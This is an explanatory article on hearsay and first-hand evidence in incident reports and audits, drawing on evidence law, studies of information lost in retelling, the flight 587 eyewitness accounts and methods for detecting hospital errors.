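# Hearsay and first-hand evidence in incident reports and audits

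## What is hearsay, and where do logs and documents fall?

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, addressed to a person or office with the power to investigate it. Hospitals, airlines, armies, factories and software companies all collect such reports. In an audit, an outsider examines an organisation's records and conduct and gives an opinion on them. People who write either document must decide whether to include only what they saw or to add colleagues' accounts, paperwork and machine records. A report limited to what its writer saw leaves out rumour, but it can also leave out the only evidence there was. Courts have the most detailed rules on this choice, known as hearsay rules, and their vocabulary has spread well beyond the courtroom.

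In a hypothetical warehouse accident, a forklift clips a storage rack, a pallet falls, and a worker breaks her wrist. A packer in the aisle sees it happen and thinks the driver was going too fast. At lunch, the packer tells a colleague who was in another building at the time. The shift supervisor arrives 15 minutes after the fall, looks at the bent rack, talks to the driver and the packer, and writes a report. The forklift's control unit has stored a log entry with the time, a speed of 14 km/h and the moment of braking.

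First-hand evidence is an account by someone who perceived the event, such as the packer, or a record from a device that registered it, such as the control unit's line. Second-hand evidence is an account from someone who learned of the event from another person or from a record, as the colleague did. The supervisor's report contains both, since he saw the rack himself but only heard about the speed. Each claim in a document has its own basis of knowledge, meaning how the person making the claim came to know it, so it makes little sense to label a whole document first-hand or second-hand.

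Hearsay is a legal term for a statement that someone made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that its content is true. In the US federal courts, the definition is in Rule 801 of a code that Congress enacted in 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the text as of December 2024. Hearsay is not the same as second-hand evidence. If the packer writes down what she saw and then does not attend the trial, her note is first-hand evidence and also hearsay.

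Whether words are hearsay also depends on why a party offers them. Suppose the supervisor sat at the same lunch table, and a lawyer wants to show only that he had heard a complaint about speeding. The packer's words are not hearsay for that purpose, because they show he heard a complaint whether or not she was right. *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) includes a similar example from the notes of the committee that drafted the federal rules. A car maker had cancelled a dealer's franchise and offered customers' letters of complaint to show why. The letters could explain the decision even if every complaint in them was unfounded.

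Under Rule 602, an ordinary witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that she has personal knowledge of it. Her own testimony can supply that evidence. The colleague has no personal knowledge of the forklift's speed, but he does have personal knowledge of the lunch conversation because he heard it. The hearsay rule separately determines whether the jury may treat that conversation as proof of the speed.

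### Why courts distrust hearsay

Any witness can go wrong in perceiving, remembering or describing an event. Some writers add insincerity as a fourth fault. Anglo-American courts try to expose these faults by having witnesses testify under oath, in front of whoever decides the facts, and under cross-examination. When the packer spoke at lunch, she took no oath, no juror could watch her, and no lawyer could ask how far away she stood or whether a stack of boxes blocked her view. Cross-examining the colleague would not test her account, since he can only repeat what she said.

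The drafters were cautious about all three safeguards. They called the oath "perhaps less effective than in an earlier time", reported the value of demeanour as a traditional belief, and described faith in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope". An amendment to Rule 801 shows that cross-examination now matters most. Under the older text, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts her testimony counts as proof of the facts only if she gave it under penalty of perjury, in a deposition or at a proceeding such as a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition by an order of 8 April, with effect from 1 December 2026. If the packer tells the supervisor that the driver was speeding and later testifies that he was not, the hearsay rule will no longer stop a jury from taking her first version as the truth, as long as a lawyer can question her about it in court.

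The drafting committee did not want to exclude all hearsay. When the choice was between imperfect evidence and none, it wrote, "only clear folly would dictate an across-the-board policy of doing without". The committee considered abolishing the rule against hearsay. It also considered letting judges weigh the value of each item against the risk of prejudice, but rejected this because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. It kept the common-law scheme of a general ban with fixed classes of exception, though it recorded the standard complaints that this scheme is bulky and complex and does not separate good hearsay from bad very realistically. The exceptions matter more than the ban for reports, because most workplace and official paperwork reaches a jury through one of them.

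### Three accident reports in court

*§ 33.10 Business Records*, a legal textbook chapter, sets out the requirements of Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records. Someone must have made the record at or near the time of the event, either from first-hand knowledge or from information passed on by a person with such knowledge. The clerk who types the entry therefore need not have seen the event, as long as the information came from someone who did. The business must also keep the record in the course of its regular activity and make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must show all this, though a certificate can replace the testimony. Even then, the court excludes the record if the opponent shows that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

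In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court refused to admit a police report under a state statute on business records. A motorcyclist had died in a collision with a truck, and an officer who arrived afterwards wrote the report after talking to people at the scene. The officer had a duty to record accurately what he heard, but the bystanders had no duty to tell him anything accurately, and it was unclear whether they had seen the collision or were repeating what others had told them. Courts still require that everyone who supplied or passed on the information acted under a business duty, unless another exception covers the outsider's words. In the warehouse, a packer whose job includes reporting accidents to the supervisor would probably meet this requirement, but a visiting lorry driver would not.

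A duty to make a record does not by itself make the record admissible, as the US Supreme Court held in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A train had hit a car at a level crossing. Two days later the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railway official and a representative of the state's utilities commission, and he died before the trial. The railway offered the statement as a business record. The engineer had first-hand knowledge from being in the cab, and the railway routinely took such statements, but the Court excluded this one because a railway's business is running trains and such reports are mainly for use in lawsuits. The appeals court had gone further and described reports of this kind as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent".

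Harvard Wiki's *Accident Reports*, a law-school teaching page, says that under the modern rule an accident report's admissibility depends on whether it is trustworthy, rather than on whether it was made routinely. Its practice problem is a collision between a car and a bus. The car's driver writes a memo an hour later, the bus driver fills in his employer's standard form after three hours, and each blames the other for running a red light. Both drivers were there, but using a standard form doesn't remove the bus driver's interest in the outcome. The same is true of a forklift driver who fills in an accident form when his job is at stake.

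Official investigations have their own hearsay exception. *Rule 803(8)* lets courts admit a public office's record of its activities and of matters its staff observed under a legal duty to report, except police observations in a criminal case. It also lets them admit "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" in civil cases and against the government in criminal ones. For years courts disagreed over whether an investigator's opinion about a cause counts as a factual finding.

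The Supreme Court settled this in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training aircraft had crashed in 1982, killing the instructor and her student, and their spouses sued the manufacturer, arguing that the engine had lost power. A Navy officer who had not seen the crash investigated it under the service's own procedures, which do not follow the courtroom's rules of evidence. He wrote that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what had happened, but that the most probable cause was a pilot's failure to keep the proper distance from another aircraft. The Court held that a trial judge may admit such a conclusion if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. The drafters of the rules had suggested judging trustworthiness by how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to bias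 the result. The jury may still reject the conclusion.

The judges in these cases examined how the information had travelled and what interests the people who handled it had, and nearness to the event was not decisive. The Court excluded the account of the engineer, who was closest to what happened, but allowed the conclusion of the Navy officer, who was furthest from it. Even when an official report is admissible, a statement quoted in it may not be. If the Navy officer quotes a mechanic, the quotation is a second layer of hearsay, and Rule 805 requires a separate exception for each layer.

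English civil courts admit hearsay and consider many of the same questions when deciding how much weight to give it. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 ended the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases, though a party that wants to rely on it should normally give notice. The Act lists factors for the judge to weigh, including whether the party could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness, how soon after the event the statement was made, whether it was passed along by several people, and whether anyone had a motive to conceal or misrepresent. Criminal courts are stricter. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 excludes hearsay unless it meets one of several conditions, one of which is that admitting it is in the interests of justice. In an English civil claim over the broken wrist, the court would admit the colleague's story from lunch, and the other side would argue that it proves little.

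### Records with no human speaker

A speed reading in the forklift's log is not hearsay. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it, and no person asserts anything when a control unit records a speed. Oaths and cross-examination also don't help here, because they guard against dishonesty and faulty memory, which don't apply to a sensor.

The forklift's record can still be wrong. The clock may have drifted, a worn tyre may have thrown off the speed reading, the file may belong to another forklift, or somebody may have edited it before handing it over. Lawyers distinguish between authenticity, which is whether the record is what its owner claims it to be, and accuracy, which is whether the device measured correctly. A chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and who could have changed it, helps establish authenticity. Rule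 901(b)(9) involves both, because a party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing that process or system and showing that it gives accurate results. A *Texas Law Review* essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. An October 2025 memo to the federal rules committee warned that repealing the provision could cause problems for simple machine records.

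Many computer records indirectly report what a person said. If the supervisor types "14 km/h" into an incident database, the printout still contains his assertion. Under English criminal law, if the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information from a person, the party offering the output must prove that the information was accurate. The two kinds of content are harder to separate in the logs of AI agents, which can combine recorded actions with text that a model composed.

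Software that draws conclusions poses another problem. Rule 702 requires a human expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, describes how a party might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's output without any expert, for instance through an operator who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works. The committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and no one can cross-examine an AI process.

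That reason is less decisive than it looks. Courts exclude hearsay because they cannot question the speaker, and one could argue that output nobody can question deserves the same treatment. The word "person" in Rule 801 is a stronger obstacle to treating such output as hearsay. In a forthcoming article, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin nonetheless looks to hearsay law to fill a gap in the rules. According to his abstract, which Solum (2026) reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

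The committee's own remedy was a new Rule 707. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the draft applied the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony from a human. It exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice was concerned about the rule's effect on geolocation data and surveillance footage, which courts now routinely admit. A few commentators thought there was not yet a problem that needed a rule, but the American Civil Liberties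 Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

At its meeting on 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move the rule forward and rewrote it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, allows other proof in exceptional circumstances, and requires notice to the opponent. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts at a committee session in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*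 (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI evidence project. Rule 707 is therefore not law and may never be. If it were adopted, it would probably not cover a plain speed reading, but it would cover a program's conclusion that the driver caused the accident.

### Accepting a report and believing it

Hearsay rules govern what a court may use to decide a case. An office that receives incident reports makes an earlier decision at intake, when it chooses whether to accept and look into a report. A finding is a conclusion of fact that investigators reach after weighing the evidence, often by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the fact is more likely true than not.

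Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether to admit a piece of evidence is not bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege. The judge may therefore read a hearsay statement to decide whether the jury should hear it. If the evidence is admitted, the jury can still give it no weight.

Suppose the colleague from the other building sends his lunchtime story to the company's safety office. The story is poor proof that the driver was speeding, but it is quite a good reason to open a file, because it names an eyewitness, a time and a forklift whose log somebody can copy before the unit overwrites it. An office that accepts only first-hand reports will lose that lead unless the packer writes in herself. Recording on the colleague's word that the driver was speeding would be a worse mistake, because a needless inquiry takes a few hours, while a false finding can get the driver fired. Before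 making that finding, the office needs corroboration, which means support from a source that does not depend on the first one. The control unit's log can corroborate the packer's account of the speed, but the supervisor's report cannot if he merely wrote down what she told him.

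## How far can a witness be trusted, and how much is lost in retelling?

In the warehouse example, the supervisor wrote down what the packer told him about the forklift's speed, so anyone who relies on his report depends on his memory and notes as well as her eyesight. Researchers have measured how much is lost in retelling, either by giving people known information to pass along a chain or by recording a conversation and asking one of the speakers to reconstruct it. The original witness's account is harder to test, because most accidents leave nothing to compare it with. Large air crashes are an exception, since they can leave hundreds of eyewitnesses along with wreckage, radar tracks and video.

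### What a retelling loses

Nurses hand over their patients at every change of shift, often by talking. *Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008) summarises a pilot study in which Pothier and colleagues (2005) simulated a chain of handovers. When people passed on the patient information only by speaking, all of it was lost after three handovers. When they also took notes, 31% of it was still correct after five, which means they lost about a fifth at each handover if the rate of loss was constant. When they talked and also handed over a typed sheet with all the information, almost nothing was lost. Bhabra and colleagues (2007) ran a similar simulation and found that people with a printed sheet retained 99% of the information.

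Errors on a sheet can persist too, and someone has to keep it up to date. In another study that Wong and colleagues review, Arora and colleagues (2007) compared the summaries that junior doctors write for the next shift with the medication lists in 165 patients' charts. They found discrepancies in 27% of the medication entries, and 63% of the original errors lasted beyond the first day. A standard format doesn't guarantee accuracy either. One format for exchanges between ambulance crews and emergency departments did not improve accuracy. The simulations also tested only whether people could pass on prepared facts, and nobody in them had a reason to distort them.

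An incident report more often begins with an interview. In *The reliability of hearsay testimony*, Warren and Woodall (1999) had 27 experienced professionals question preschool children about an event the children had experienced, then immediately asked the interviewers what they remembered. Checked against the transcripts, their accounts included 83% of the main activities and 65% of the details, and repeated 60% of the children's mistakes. The interviewers recalled only about 20% of the specific questions and answers, although what they did recall was highly accurate.

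*Interviewing Children* (Campbell, 2002), a psychologist's article for Michigan lawyers, describes the experiment in more detail. The children were between three and five, and had seen a magic show and a "silly doctor" visit a month earlier. Most of the interviewers believed afterwards that they had asked mainly open questions, such as "what happened?" On the videotapes, more than 80% of their questions were specific or closed, and 16% were leading, meaning they suggested their own answers. The interviewers could evidently remember individual questions correctly and still be wrong about how they had run the interview.

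An interviewer's question can create the witness's answer. In one interview that Campbell reproduces, the interviewer asked how Traci, who had played the doctor, checked the child's arm. The child replied that she had put something on it. Traci had placed the arm on a scale, but the interviewer misunderstood and asked whether it was paint. The child agreed, and under further questions added that the paint was black and had come off while he slept. The interviewer later reported, as the child's own story, that Traci had painted his whole arm black. Campbell chose his excerpts to argue for compulsory videotaping, so they show how such an error arises but not how often.

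Even notes taken during an interview can omit much of what was said. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews*, compared investigators' "verbatim" notes of 20 interviews about alleged child abuse with audiotapes of the interviews. The notes omitted 57% of what the interviewers said and 25% of the relevant details the children gave. Investigators recorded only 44% of the children's details under the right type of question, and they tended to record answers to narrow questions as if they had followed open ones.

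Campbell describes eight Israeli investigators who had an average of 12 years' experience and were required by law to take such notes. He adds that they failed to record 53% of their own suggestive remarks. That is close to the 57% they omitted overall, so they do not seem to have left out suggestive remarks selectively. The bias came from how they classified what they wrote down, which made the children's answers look more spontaneous than they were.

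The difficulty of talking with small children probably explains only part of this forgetting. *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999) agrees that keeping a child on the subject takes unusual attention. But it also cites an experiment by Stafford and colleagues (1987) in which people recalled about 10% of a conversation's content immediately afterwards and 4% a month later. Listeners remember the exact wording of jokes and insults better, but that is little help in investigating a workplace accident.

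Bruck and colleagues asked 24 mothers to find out from their children what had happened during a play session of about 20 minutes. About three days later, the mothers remembered the meaning of the conversation better than its wording. They had trouble recalling whether the child had volunteered a statement or answered a prompt, and even which of them had said something. The half who knew beforehand that the researchers would test their memory did no better than the rest. Recording a witness interview is therefore more reliable than telling the supervisor to listen carefully.

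Across these studies, a single retelling preserved the gist fairly well but not the basis for the claim. For example, "The packer said he was speeding" may mean that she volunteered it or that she nodded when the supervisor suggested it. A reader of the report can't tell which, and the supervisor may no longer remember.

### How much weaker the evidence becomes

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose the packer reports speeding 90% of the time when a driver was speeding and 10% of the time when he was not. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9.

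After hearing the report, a person's odds should be their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. If the safety office first thinks there is a one in ten chance that the driver was speeding, its odds are 1 to 9. The packer's report is strong evidence, but it raises those odds only to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%, so the office should still be undecided.

Now the office hears the story only from the colleague, who reverses it 10% of the time. If the driver was speeding, the office hears "speeding" when the packer was right and the colleague repeated her correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or when she was wrong and he reversed her mistake (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total probability of 0.82. If the driver was not speeding, the probability that the office hears "speeding" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The ratio of 0.82 to 0.18 is about 4.6, roughly half the ratio of 9 for the packer's own word. Each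 further retelling with the same error rate lowers the ratio again.

| Retellings after the packer | Chance of hearing "speeding" if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of speeding, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 16% |

The ratio falls towards 1, at which point hearing the story should not change anyone's mind. The first retelling does the most damage.

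In practice, people retelling an account omit things more often than they reverse them. Suppose the colleague never reverses the packer's account but forgets, at random, to pass on half of her reports of speeding. The office then hears of speeding in 45% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. The ratio is still 9, so a report that reaches the office is as strong as one heard directly from the packer. The absence of a report, however, is much weaker evidence than before. If the packer herself did not report speeding, that would count against it by a factor of 9, but if the office hears nothing from the colleague, the factor is about 1.7 (0.95 divided by 0.55). An office that depends on retold accounts should be slow to conclude from their absence that nothing happened.

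The painted arm is a worse case than either of these. The interviewer's question would probably have led the child to say "paint" whether or not Traci had used any, so the answer was almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio was close to 1) even before anyone retold it.

### Counting one witness several times

Suppose three colleagues heard the packer's story at lunch, and each writes to the safety office. Each letter has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. If the office treats the letters as independent, it will multiply the three ratios to get about 95 and raise its estimate of the probability that the driver was speeding from 10% to 91%. Many people would consider that enough to discipline the driver.

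The correct ratio cannot exceed 9, because everything the colleagues know about the driver came from the packer. If the colleagues made their errors independently, the three letters together have a ratio of about 8.9, and the probability is just under 50%. The letters' agreement makes it almost certain what the packer said, but it doesn't make her any less likely to have been mistaken.

Letters of this kind rarely look like copies. One writer mentions the bent rack, another mentions the driver's reputation, and a third leaves out the lunch and writes, "the forklift was speeding". The office has to ask each writer how he knows in order to spot the common source. It should ask early, since Bruck and colleagues found that people lose track of who said what within days.

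### What the witnesses of flight 587 saw

American Airlines flight 587 crashed into the Belle Harbor district of New York shortly after take-off on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. In June 2002 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes, published a first summary of 349 eyewitness accounts. Of the witnesses, 52% reported a fire while the aircraft was in the air, and 20% specifically reported that there was none.

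NTSB's *Witness Group Factual Report* (August 2002) gives a fuller count and explains the method. The investigators had written statements from 138 people, their own interviews with 66, FBI interview summaries for 141 and police information for 224. Those figures add up to 569, but there were only 354 witnesses, so a tally of documents would have counted many people more than once. The group counted each person once and accepted only first-person accounts. When a driver said that his wife had been in the car, it did not count her as a witness on his word.

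The overlapping sources also showed how retelling introduced errors in an actual investigation. Two summaries of the same witness's account could conflict, with an FBI agent recording that the left engine had come off and a police officer recording the right. Sometimes the witness saw parts fall according to one summary but saw none according to the other. The group gave priority to the witness's own written statement, then to its own interviews, and then to FBI and police summaries, which it ranked equally. If it could not resolve a disagreement between left and right, it recorded an unspecified engine. If the summaries directly contradicted each other, it left that category blank.

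In the final tally, 198 of the 354 witnesses (56%) reported fire, 77 (22%) specifically reported no fire, and the remaining 79 did neither. "Fire" included sparks and an orange glow. The most common location was the fuselage, with 83 reports, but others placed the fire on either wing, either engine or the tail. The figures for turns changed more between the two summaries. In June, 18% of witnesses reported the aircraft turning or banking right and 18% left, while in August the shares were 8% and 19%. The August document does not explain the change, but the share for right turns more than halved on much the same evidence, so it depends heavily on who does the coding.

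The board eventually concluded that the tail's upright fin had broken off in flight. The first officer had responded to turbulence from another aircraft's wake with unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal movements, which put more load on the fin than it was designed to bear. The board thought witnesses who reported a fire had most likely seen fuel burning as it first escaped, or the effects of compressor surges, which disrupt the airflow through a jet engine.

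On that account, many of the people who reported fire were right about what they perceived. They would have been wrong only if they had concluded that a fire brought the aircraft down. A fatal fire would have led people to report flames, but so would a broken tail followed by burning fuel. The 198 people's reports can therefore be good evidence that something burned, but they are almost no evidence of why the aircraft fell, because their likelihood ratio on that question is not far from 1, however many reports there are.

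The NTSB's totals cannot settle whether the fire came before or after the fin broke off because, as the NTSB warned, they did not relate to the time or duration of what people saw. Individual accounts differ on the order of events. Witness 163, about two miles away, saw the tail section separate and, a second or two later, something ignite near the left engine. Witness 62, who was driving near a bridge at a similar distance, described a puff of white smoke, then an explosion, then falling debris. Anyone who first noticed the accident because of the explosion could easily have mistaken the middle of it for the beginning.

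Witnesses 134 and 346 stood about five blocks apart, roughly a mile from where the aircraft came down. Witness 346 heard a loud pop or explosion, saw the left engine on fire, and noticed what he believed was the top of the tail falling. Witness 134 was working on a lift 20 feet above the ground and watched for an estimated 10 to 15 seconds. He saw a puff of smoke near the tail, then the fin coming away with the rudder, then the rudder detaching from the fin. He never saw a fire. The two disagreed about whether there was a fire, which the public summary had put first, but both reported part of the tail coming off, which was what mattered.

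Only 39 of the 354 witnesses (11%) reported a piece of the tail coming off, while more than twice as many reported a fire on the fuselage. An investigator who followed the more common report would have started with the fire. One who looked for specific details to check against the wreckage would have started with witness 134. Being close did not guarantee a more useful account. A witness three blocks from the accident site described the left engine falling off and saw no flames, while another, at the airport 5.5 miles away, noticed that something seemed to be missing from the tail. None of the witnesses could have seen how the first officer used the pedals.

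### Late statements and shared memories

In ranking its sources, the NTSB preferred a late account in the witness's own words to a summary that someone else might have written much earlier. FBI agents and police officers were already canvassing the neighbourhood when the NTSB's witness group formed on the day of the crash. The group posted its questionnaires between 21 November and 9 January, from nine days to more than eight weeks after the accident. The witnesses' own accounts avoided a note-taker's errors, but they could still include anything the witnesses had picked up from neighbours or television in the meantime.

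Bruck and colleagues review experiments on cryptomnesia, in which people claim someone else's idea as their own without noticing. Those experiments concern ideas and sentences rather than sightings of an accident, so they don't show how many of the flight 587 witnesses borrowed a detail. They do show that a sincere person can be wrong about where an idea came from. A witness who has borrowed a detail in this way will describe it as something she saw, and an office that accepts only first-hand accounts will accept it.

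Questions can also introduce details. The questionnaire first asked what the witness saw or heard, then listed points to discuss if they applied, including smoke, fire and parts falling from the aircraft. Asking the open question first is sensible, but a witness who receives everything on one sheet can read the specific points before answering it. The NTSB published the form with its report, so readers can at least see what prompted the answers, while most incident files contain the answers without the questions.

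A recording of the first interview would largely have removed the need to choose between an early account and a direct one. It would also have kept the interviewer's questions. Lamb and colleagues found that even trained note-takers lost these.

### When a first-hand limit helps

A rule that admits only first-hand accounts helps most when a story has passed through several people by word of mouth and nobody wrote it down. In the example above, the ratio for the packer's account fell by about two-thirds after two retellings, and in the nursing simulation all the information was lost after three spoken handovers. If the packer still works at the warehouse, the office will learn far more from an hour with her than from another letter about what people are saying.

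A rule against second-hand accounts also helps an office that cannot tell how many independent sources it has. Ten letters about the forklift may come from ten observers or from people repeating the same lunch conversation. The rule excludes the repeated accounts without the office having to trace them. Asking every writer who told them the story is usually better, if they can remember, because it identifies the repeated accounts and still preserves the lead. When weeks have passed and nobody remembers where they heard the story, excluding second-hand accounts is safer, at least for findings.

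The limit works properly only if someone interviews the observers early and separately. If the packer and a visiting lorry driver both saw the fall and then spent an hour discussing it, both can still give first-hand accounts, but the office can no longer treat those accounts as independent. The interviewer should begin with an open question, record the answer, and keep what a person saw separate from what she thinks caused it. All 354 witnesses to the crash of flight 587 would have passed a first-hand test, but the test would not have stopped anyone from blaming the fire.

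There is much less reason to exclude second-hand material that comes with a good record. A technician who was at home during the accident can still provide a copy of the forklift's log, which does not fade as a memory does. His summary of the log is a retelling, as an AI system's would be, but the office can check it as long as it has the log.

The limit does the most harm when the original observer can't be reached. Suppose the packer has left the company and cannot be found, but three colleagues have written matching letters about what she told them. If their errors are independent, the letters together have a likelihood ratio of about 8.9, close to the 9 of her own testimony. An office that rejects all three letters because none of the writers saw the forklift loses nearly all the evidence she could have given.

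## What is missed when only direct observation counts?

An office that rejects second-hand reports rarely finds out what it has missed, because it has no record of those cases. Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers have measured what gets missed, by searching for mistakes with several methods and comparing the results.

Two of these comparisons seem to contradict each other. Flynn and colleagues (2002) looked for medication errors using trained observers, patients' charts and staff incident reports. The observers found the most, according to the National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007). *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared staff reports with automated indicators and a structured review of patients' records. The review found about 90% of the harm detected by any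 method, although the reviewers had seen none of it happen.

### Errors on the ward and harm in the chart

*Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes the usual observation study, in which an observer follows a nurse on a medication round, writes down each dose and compares the notes with the prescriptions. The observer may see the nurse hand over two tablets, but only the prescription shows that the patient should have had one. Researchers generally treat this method as the standard for detecting such errors, yet it relies on documents as well as direct observation.

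Barker, Flynn and colleagues (2002), in *Medication errors observed in 36 health care facilities*, used observers in hospitals and nursing facilities in Georgia and Colorado. They found errors in 605 of 3,216 doses, or 19%, according to a summary in *Personalised, predictive and preventive medication process in hospitals*, a survey of Czech hospitals. Wrong timing made up 43% of the errors and omitted doses another 30%. A late dose may leave no trace in the chart if the nurse signs for it as usual, so observers would probably find more of these errors than chart reviewers.

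Classen and colleagues instead counted unintended physical injuries that medical care caused or contributed to, if they led to death or to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital. They drew a random sample of 795 adult patients from three large US hospitals in October 2004. Four non-physician reviewers searched the records for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they found a trigger, they read further, and a physician had to confirm any harm they identified.

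| Method | Harmful events found | Share of all events found | Events in which the patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record review | 354 | 90% | 4 |
| Automated indicators from discharge codes | 35 | 9% | 4 |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 1% | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 100% | 8 |

The three counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event or events found by more than one method were counted only once. If there was no overlap, the record review missed half of the deaths, which is a reason to keep the automated indicators even though they found few other events.

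The two studies disagree much less than they seem to, because they counted different things. Most doses that arrive an hour late hurt nobody, and many injuries involve no mistake that a bystander could see. In Classen and colleagues' sample, 72 of the 393 events were infections that patients caught in hospital. Nobody sees bacteria enter a wound, but a nurse may record a fever, a laboratory may report a positive culture the next day, and a doctor may then order an antibiotic. Each of them has first-hand knowledge of only one step, so someone has to read the entries together to recognise a hospital infection.

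A trigger is weak evidence on its own, since doctors stop drugs for many harmless reasons. At one hospital, Classen and colleagues checked for false alarms by having a separate team read everything available on the same patients, including financial records and their longer medical history. Measured against that review, the trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients who had been harmed and wrongly flagged none of the others. The reviewers used triggers as a reason to open a file rather than as a finding, as a safety office might use a lunchtime story about a forklift.

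However, the benchmark was itself a review of records, so it could not include harm that nobody had written down. The authors acknowledge that studies using direct observation find higher rates. They also had an interest in the result, as all of them had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method and paid for part of the study.

No single method comes close to finding every injury. The National Academies cite a comparison by Jha and colleagues (1998), in which three methods together detected 617 injuries from drugs. Chart review found 65% of them, automated surveillance 45% and voluntary reports 4%. Chart review and automated surveillance overlapped on only 12% of the injuries.

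That small overlap suggests that all three methods missed many more injuries. Chart review caught about 27% of the injuries that the computer found (12 of 45). If it caught the same share of all injuries, the 401 it found would imply a total of roughly 1,500. This estimate assumes that the two methods worked independently, and it is too high if injuries that were hard to find in a chart were easier for the computer to detect. The National Academies note that different methods do seem to suit different types of event.

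### Why people who were there do not report

Nurses and doctors on a ward are at least as close to events as a visiting observer, yet they voluntarily reported almost none of the harmful events in these comparisons. At the hospital that Classen and colleagues checked in detail, the other two methods found 174 harmful events, none of which staff had reported. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety.

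An observer's job is to watch and record every dose, including the correct ones, whereas a nurse has other work to do and must realise that something went wrong, then decide to report it. The National Academies list time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of any perceived benefit among the reasons staff don't report errors. Hospitals that promised not to punish staff received more reports, but still far fewer than the number of errors. The success of trained observers is therefore a poor argument for an incident scheme that relies on eyewitnesses to volunteer reports.

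In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a more recent interview study in an Australian health district, participants described front-line clinicians as the main detectors of errors arising from electronic medication systems. Pharmacists noticed them when reviewing orders, and nurses when doing checks before giving a drug. The study did not count how often clinicians filed reports about the errors they caught, so it does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence.

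Some participants also thought that nurses had trouble distinguishing the prescription a doctor intended from the one in the system. If a doctor picks the wrong drug from a menu and the nurse gives what the screen shows, an observer who compares the dose with the prescription will mark it as correct. Finding the error requires a diagnosis, an earlier prescription or a conversation with the doctor, which the observer can't get by watching a medication round.

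### How the Pentagon judges reports of civilian deaths

After an air strike, the people who saw the dead are usually relatives, neighbours and rescuers, and the military often cannot reach them. Their accounts tend to arrive second-hand, through local media or monitoring groups. The military has its own first-hand evidence in its aircraft's video and its logs of where and when it struck. Its assessors have to decide what to do when nothing in those records matches a family's account.

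The US Department of Defense's Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), requires commanders preparing for a conflict to set up assessment cells, small staffs that collect reports of harm to civilians. A cell must consider information from the military's own units and from outside the government, including aid organisations, social media and members of the public. It then decides whether US operations more likely than not caused the harm. Assessors must not have been directly involved in the event.

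Under this standard, assessors should conclude that an operation killed civilians if there is reason to believe it did, unless other evidence gives greater reason to believe it did not. They do not need to examine imagery, so a credible account from a monitoring group can be enough when the military has no evidence against it.

Requiring imagery would have ruled out many true reports, because an overhead camera records only what is in its view. Video of a house may show a man crossing the yard and miss the family asleep inside. Suppose, for illustration, that civilians in a targeted building appear on video 30% of the time. If an assessor initially puts the chance that civilians were inside at 50%, a video showing none should lower it only to 41%, which is far from proof that the building was empty.

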